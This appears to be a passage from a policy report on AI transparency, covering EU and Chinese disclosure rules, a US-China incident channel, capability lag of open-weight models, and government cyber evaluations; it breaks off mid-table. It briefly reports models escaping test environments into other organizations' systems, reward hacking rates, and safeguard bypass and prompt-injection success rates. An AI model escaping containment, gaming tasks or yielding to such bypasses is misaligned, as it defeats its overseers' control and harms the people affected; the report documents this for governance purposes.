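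The Commission first used its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

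Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an October interview with the German news agency dpa that Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). She named OpenAI and Anthropic but none of the Chinese companies.

One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, but she did not specify which set the Chinese companies received. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone and explains that they had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If the Chinese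 companies were all in that group, the requests would provide little information about dangerous capabilities.

The legal force of the requests is also a little unclear. According to dpa, the companies had to answer, but Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model.

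By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). So some Chinese companies may have answered, but the Commission has not published the replies or a list of who sent them.

In its next known step, on November 6, the Commission sent further questions to two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about models that had escaped from test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission probably knows even less about incidents at laboratories in China, where journalists and former employees have less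 freedom to reveal them.

Developers can also accept closer scrutiny by signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet their legal duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Foreign signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

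The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, contained no Chinese company. Arab48's account from October 2026 mentions none either, though it names only five signatories. A developer that has not signed must still obey the law but has to show compliance in its own way, so the AI Office has to do more work to compare it with other developers.

European officials have begun testing Chinese models without their developers' help. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre and at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The centre runs the published weights on its own secure computers and has not discussed special access with the developers. Such tests cannot cover models that a laboratory uses internally but has not released.

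### What China requires of its own developers

In some respects, China regulates its AI companies more closely than American states do, but mainly to control the content AI products give the public. The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots.

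A company's filing typically includes its assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as threats to the state, discrimination and privacy violations. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers sampled must be acceptable. A model that could help with a cyberattack could still pass if no test question covered that attack.

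Almost all of this information stays with the regulator. The public sees lists of approved services, which give little more than each service's name, owner and filing date. By the end of March 2025, the national total had reached 346 services.

Other Chinese rules add some disclosure:

- *Labelling.* Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with visible labels in many cases and hidden markers in the file's data. The public can see some of these labels, but they identify where content came from and reveal nothing about the model's dangers.
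- *Incident reporting.* Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours. The rules concern events such as large data leaks and major outages. A model that deceived its developer without damaging a network or exposing data would probably not be reportable.
- *The national risk framework.* A standards committee under the internet regulator published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework covers risks that American legislators would recognize, including misuse for weapons, loss of human control and the spread of open-source models. It is guidance and does not require a laboratory to publish or submit anything.

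China's rules do not provide for sharing the filed information with other governments. They apply to services offered to the public inside China, so a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model's weights does not receive the assessment filed for the Chinese chatbot built on the same model. Translating the filings would be of limited help to foreign readers, because most of the tests concern speech that is legal in their countries.

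China has the same problem with foreign developers as other countries do. Under its Interim Measures, the regulator can arrange technical measures to block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. This keeps the service away from most Chinese users but does not make its developer disclose anything.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Neither country's rules give the other information, so the two governments would have to agree on a separate channel. They took a first step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when they established a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

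InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents but had not settled which incidents would justify using it, what each side would share or when it would begin.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the United States and China first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country.

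The state transparency laws would provide only part of what Triolo describes. A break-in by an AI agent is not in itself a critical safety incident, so an agent could copy files from a Chinese company's servers without creating a duty to report in California or New York. If a developer did file a report, it would go to a state office. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", but the law does not mention foreign governments, and a state agency is unlikely to contact Beijing on its own.

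The talks between the United States and China continued in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful even without an incident channel, because officials in one country could learn which dangers the other tests for. But shared methods would not show how any particular Chinese model had performed.

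Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not require laboratories to disclose anything.

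*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that China and the United States had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for November 27. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round.

Rivalry between the United States and China limits what either is likely to reveal. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees the other's laboratories as a threat has reason to ask for warnings about their failures, but also to hide failures at its own laboratories, since an incident report can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Even a working channel would only pass information between officials, and neither government has promised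 to publish what it learns.

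## How quickly capability spreads beyond the covered developers

The transparency laws focus on companies with very large training runs and high revenue. How much officials miss by ignoring other developers depends on how soon those developers reach the same abilities. *Capability lag* is the time between when a model first reaches a level of ability and when a model from another group first matches it. Most researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones. This only roughly separates covered from uncovered developers, since OpenAI publishes some weights and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Most estimates of the lag from 2026 are between three and eight months.

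### Three ways to measure the lag

The most common method compares the dates on which models reached similar scores on a combined index. Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in Epoch's earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

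The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It was therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule. The margins of error overlap so widely that the looser rule may well have put it level with Gemini 3 Pro or a later model.

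Some analysts measure the lag only on the day an open-weight model is released, when it is shortest. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, used this method and found lags of roughly two to six months for models released since May 2024, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On its release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

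A simpler method compares scores on one test. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, 3 percent below Anthropic's 83.4. But such a difference can't be read as a length of time, and it can mislead because it shrinks as both models approach the maximum score. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

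Developers can also choose the comparison that suits them. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own, unverified results for its next model, GLM-5.3. The model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5 against 83.8 percent), but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4 against 78.0 percent).

The third method compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every d months, the lag is:

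lag = d × log₂(H_closed ÷ H_open)

H_closed and H_open are the lengths of the longest tasks that the best closed and open-weight models can complete. If these are eight hours and two hours, and the length doubles every four months, open-weight models are two doublings, or eight months, behind. Task length reflects practical usefulness better than a quiz score does, but the calculation assumes steady doubling and requires tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

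### Different lags for the same model

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, so their results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only cyber abilities. CAISI measured both general and cyber abilities.

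| Test | Tester | Closed model with similar results | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber tests | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined general tests | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

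AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. In the long simulations, a model must attack a whole computer network by itself. Attacking the network that AISI describes in most detail requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

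AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag also covers DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse than that range suggests in the long simulation of a 32-step network. There it scored below Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability.

Private tests tend to show longer lags than public ones. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suggests a plausible reason: developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for public tests.

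It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its 2026 results suggest that open-weight developers were catching up in cyber. In October 2026, however, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips and stronger defences against distillation could lengthen the general lag to nine months. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* likewise describes the supply of advanced chips and memory as the main limit on Chinese laboratories. These reasons are plausible, but the later estimates come from different tests and do not prove that the lag has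 grown.

Evidence on biology is much thinner, although help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers the state laws address. There seems to be no published lag comparable to the cyber figures. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The same report puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months, but that figure may not apply to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

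### The access effect and the performance effect

The leading developers can stay ahead even when the lag is short. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by two effects of more efficient training. Through the *access effect*, a given level of performance requires less compute, so more developers can afford it. Through the *performance effect*, a given amount of compute produces a better model, so the developers with the most compute can reach levels that nobody has reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described the same two effects for methods that let models learn from less data.

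The earlier formula for falling compute requirements also gives the time by which a developer with less compute trails the leader. If training efficiency grows by a factor of r every year, this is:

delay in years = log(C_large ÷ C_small) ÷ log r

Here C_large and C_small are the amounts of training compute available to the two developers. By the time the smaller developer catches up, the larger one will have used the same improvements to build a more capable model.

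Some developers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose training compute Epoch estimates at about five times the American threshold. Six and a half months later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on the ECI (148.2 against 147.4) with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute, so if efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, the formula predicts a delay of two and a half to four years.

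The comparison exaggerates Moonshot's achievement, because Grok 4 seems to have made poor use of its compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which scored higher a month later, used about an eighth as much. The compute figures are also rough. But the formula leaves out several advantages that developers gain by following others, such as distillation and knowing which methods have already worked.

If Pilz, Heim and Brown are right, the developers with the most compute will usually encounter a new danger first, and those are mainly the companies the state laws cover. Cyber ability has followed this pattern so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five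 months later an open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but their account is broadly consistent with Barry's estimate of six to seven months.

The pattern is less reliable when an ability depends more on specialized training than on scale. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes its cyber skills to expanded reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon test of attacks on browser software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent in July 2026, and about five weeks later Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3. The two testers may have set up the test differently, so the true improvement could be smaller. Still, a developer that appears far below the compute threshold probably made a large advance in a dangerous skill without training a larger base model. Such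 a developer could be the first to develop a dangerous ability that the leading companies had neglected or deliberately avoided.

### How many developers are near the frontier

In late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index, 159.4. At least seven independent developers had a model within 10 points of it. Ten points is about ten months of progress at the pace of improvement between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

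| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | Very probably |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Very probably |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Very probably |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 | Probably |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Probably not; compute seems too low |
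| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | Probably not; revenue is high enough, but compute seems too low |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | No; revenue is too low, and compute seems to be too |

All four American companies easily pass the revenue test, but it is less certain that they pass the compute test. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the American threshold, and it gives no estimate for most newer closed models. Any of the four may also have begun a larger training run without announcing it.

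xAI and DeepSeek may also belong in the table. xAI's Grok 4 was 12 points behind the leader, but it was almost a year old and xAI has since released stronger models. DeepSeek's V3.2 was 13 points behind, but V4 Pro, released in April, may have been close enough to be included. If both developers belong, nine were near the frontier, five American and four Chinese. xAI would very probably be a large frontier developer, and DeepSeek probably would not. Scores near the limit are also uncertain, and the error range for Alibaba's model is 147 to 159.

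The number of developers near the frontier barely changed over the preceding five months. By the same index and limit, there were at least eight at the end of 2025. xAI and DeepSeek were clearly among them, but Meta was not yet. But the number that had reached a fixed level of ability grew quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no other developer had a model that scored 150. By late May 2026, at least six developers did, and Z.ai was a fraction of a point short. The access effect thus brought more developers to GPT-5's level while the leaders advanced beyond it.

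Chinese companies had lost ground on another index by late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. On this index, a cutoff less than 18 points below the leader would exclude every Chinese developer. According to Mint's article, China has more than 1,100 language models, so nearly all of them must be well behind.

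Z.ai is an example of how long a developer near the frontier could escape the heavier state duties. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value had reached about $65 billion by July 2026, but that its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if that continued, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. At that rate, Z.ai would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, even if it trained a model above the compute threshold in 2027.

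### Publication, affordability and use

When a developer publishes a capable model, not everyone immediately gains the same ability. Someone has to pay to run the model and then make it do something useful.

Criminal groups, small companies and university laboratories could all afford to run a leading open-weight model, though it takes far more than a home computer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at 700 billion parameters. In the compressed format that CAISI used, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights fill about 700 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model and leave some room for its calculations. If each chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour, the server costs $16 to $32 an hour, or about $12,000 to $23,000 for a month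 of continuous use.

Most users can pay much less by sending requests to a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A host can monitor its customers and refuse suspicious requests, so an attacker might still prefer to rent a server.

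Models that people can run on their own computers take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an August 2025 study, which found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Users can then get that performance without a hosting company or a rented server, and no company sees their requests.

Benchmarks can overstate what people can do with an open-weight model. AISI's simulated networks contain no staff trying to stop the attack, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model tuned for public tests may also do worse on unfamiliar work. On the private programming test described earlier, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were 19 points apart, compared with 12 on a well-known public one.

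Tests can also understate what an open-weight model can do. The LessWrong post warns that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the models it tested, but a determined user could retrain one or build special software around it.

A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI-based security tools, tested how well several models could find hidden flaws in specially built web applications when running its own system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $31.85 for GPT-5.6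 Sol. The costs exclude some parts of the system, and the test did not include Anthropic's models, so the result does not show that open-weight models have caught up in general.

Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only a single click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in the browser's source code before the update reaches users.

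Safeguards may narrow the practical gap further. When CAISI compared abilities, it switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved building attacks. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. An attacker who cannot get around a closed model's safeguards may be able to do more with an open-weight model that is several months behind.

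## What voluntary disclosure and outside testing can replace

Outsiders can learn about a developer with no disclosure duties by reading what it chooses to publish and by testing the models it releases. Chinese laboratories often describe how they built an open-weight model but publish little about its dangers. Government testers have recently measured some of those dangers within weeks of a release.

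### Two indices of company disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities began the index in 2023. It gives one point for each of 100 items. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could contest their scores before publication.

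The average score in 2025 was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The 2025 index was stricter, with 55 new items and only 9 unchanged ones, so the fall probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. But some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute.

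Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of invited companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented its results as current in October 2026.

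The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. It collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies until June 3, 2026, and arranged them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

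The table compares the results for those nine companies. The state laws probably cover the first five as large frontier developers, but not the other four.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (overall grade) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (information sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B- |
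| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D- |

On the Transparency Index, the five probably covered companies average 33 points and the two Chinese companies 29. The gap is much wider on the AI Safety Index, where the covered group averages 1.8 and the three Chinese companies 0.7 on the Future of Life Institute's numerical scale, in which an A is worth 4 points.

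The results differ because the Transparency Index gives every item equal weight. A company earns as much for disclosing its water use in training as for testing the model's risks before release. DeepSeek disclosed four of the nine items on computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed none. On risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each met three of the five items, DeepSeek met one and Alibaba met none.

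Companies that publish their weights averaged 50 points, against 35 for the rest. But IBM, with 95, and AI21 Labs, with 66, account for the whole difference. Wan and colleagues found that the three most influential open-weight developers in the index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

The AI Safety Index also shows which companies have written a safety framework, the central document that the state laws require. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, though several of the five had frameworks before any law required one. Voluntary disclosure has not produced a full framework at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, which are outside the state laws, and the Future of Life Institute still advises them to publish one. The experts gave xAI a failing grade overall even though it has a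 framework.

Since the previous edition in December 2025, overall grades have fallen for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and risen only for Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

### What the indices miss

The Transparency Index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company would gain points for publishing alarming test results. The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into answering. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources averaged 25. Some of that gap exists because the first group could disclose facts that outsiders could not have found.

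The AI Safety Index is closer to a measure of safety, but it relies on expert judgement. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. A low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little about what it does, which are different problems for a regulator.

Neither index covers Moonshot, despite the strength of its Kimi models. Wan and colleagues invited Z.ai to take part, but it did not respond. They also left out companies that had not released a model in 2025, which excluded laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence regardless of how much money they had raised. None of their 100 items covers the risk from models that a company uses only internally.

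### Declining disclosure among open models

Larger samples of open models suggest that developers are sharing less about how they make them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and found that transparency about training data declined. In 2025, for the first time, models with only open weights overtook those that met the stricter standard of open source.

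Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data sought by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this shortcoming. Fuller disclosure is possible. A public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

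Moonshot disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K2. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA's published description lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, along with how Moonshot collected and labelled it. Without knowing the amount, outsiders cannot tell whether K3 passes the European compute threshold.

Developers also don't consistently disclose which earlier models they built on. Cursor's users, for example, had to discover this for themselves. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed this information.

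### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

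The accord hardly extends disclosure to new developers, because the state laws probably already cover five of its six signatories. The exception, Nvidia, is worth watching because it publishes open-weight models and declined to take part in the Transparency Index. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer or any of the well-funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the heavier state duties to apply.

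The external auditor could still be an improvement at the companies that signed, because only Illinois among the three states will require an audit, and not until 2028. But the public learns from an audit only if the company publishes the findings.

Earlier voluntary promises are not very encouraging, and persistent questions from outsiders seem to have led to more disclosure than promises alone. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, protect their model weights. A study cited by Wan and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing to show that they were keeping that promise. The Transparency Index then asked companies directly about weight security, and 8 of the 13 in its 2025 edition disclosed at least some of their measures.

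### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI and UK AISI both test open-weight models after release. In July 2026 they jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The first part used ExploitBench, the browser test on which Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The hardest level requires arbitrary code execution, or making the victim's computer run any program the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not reach this level on any task, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41.

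The second part used the simulated network described earlier, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. Tabbit's *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Because the steps differ in difficulty, reaching step 17 does not mean a model has done half the work.

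The two results can both be right, because an attacker can break into a badly maintained network without inventing a new browser attack. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

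Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, according to ThreatCluster. TechFeed's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a web address for the official report that dates it to July, so the agencies published it no more than 15 days after the release.

CAISI was also quick with two earlier models:

- *DeepSeek V4 Pro.* DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, and CAISI tested it that month, as NIST records. A copy of the report posted by nilen (2026), in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, carries the date May 1. The delay was therefore a month at most.
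- *Kimi K2 Thinking.* Moonshot released the model on November 6, 2025, and CAISI tested it before the end of the month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

CAISI's first study of DeepSeek took far longer. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the study compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI published it at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after the release of R1, the oldest of the three. CAISI found that under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

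Testing later became faster partly because it was narrower. The DeepSeek study covered performance, cost, security and censorship, while the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber. A government cannot assume that its testers will find out as quickly whether a new model could help with a biological weapon, because advice on biology takes longer to check.

All these tests began after the models' public release. The government has sometimes examined closed American models before release. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it before the public launch on July 9. The federal framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models, which makes a similar arrangement for them less likely.

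Government testers also examine only a tiny share of the models people can download. Tech.eu reports that Hugging Face hosts 2.5 million public models. Most are harmless or nearly identical to others, but nobody has checked which modified versions have lost their safeguards or gained dangerous capabilities.

Private testers can add to this work. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a particularly wide gap on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers took control of Google's closed model, Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3 percent of the time and of an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 percent of the time.

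Openness did not explain every result in the tracker. On *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of cases, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it has developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

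### Which facts an outsider can establish

The table compares what mandatory disclosure provides with what outsiders can find out on their own. "Paid access" means the tester sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, as an ordinary customer does.

| Fact | Who receives it under a mandate | From open weights | From paid access |
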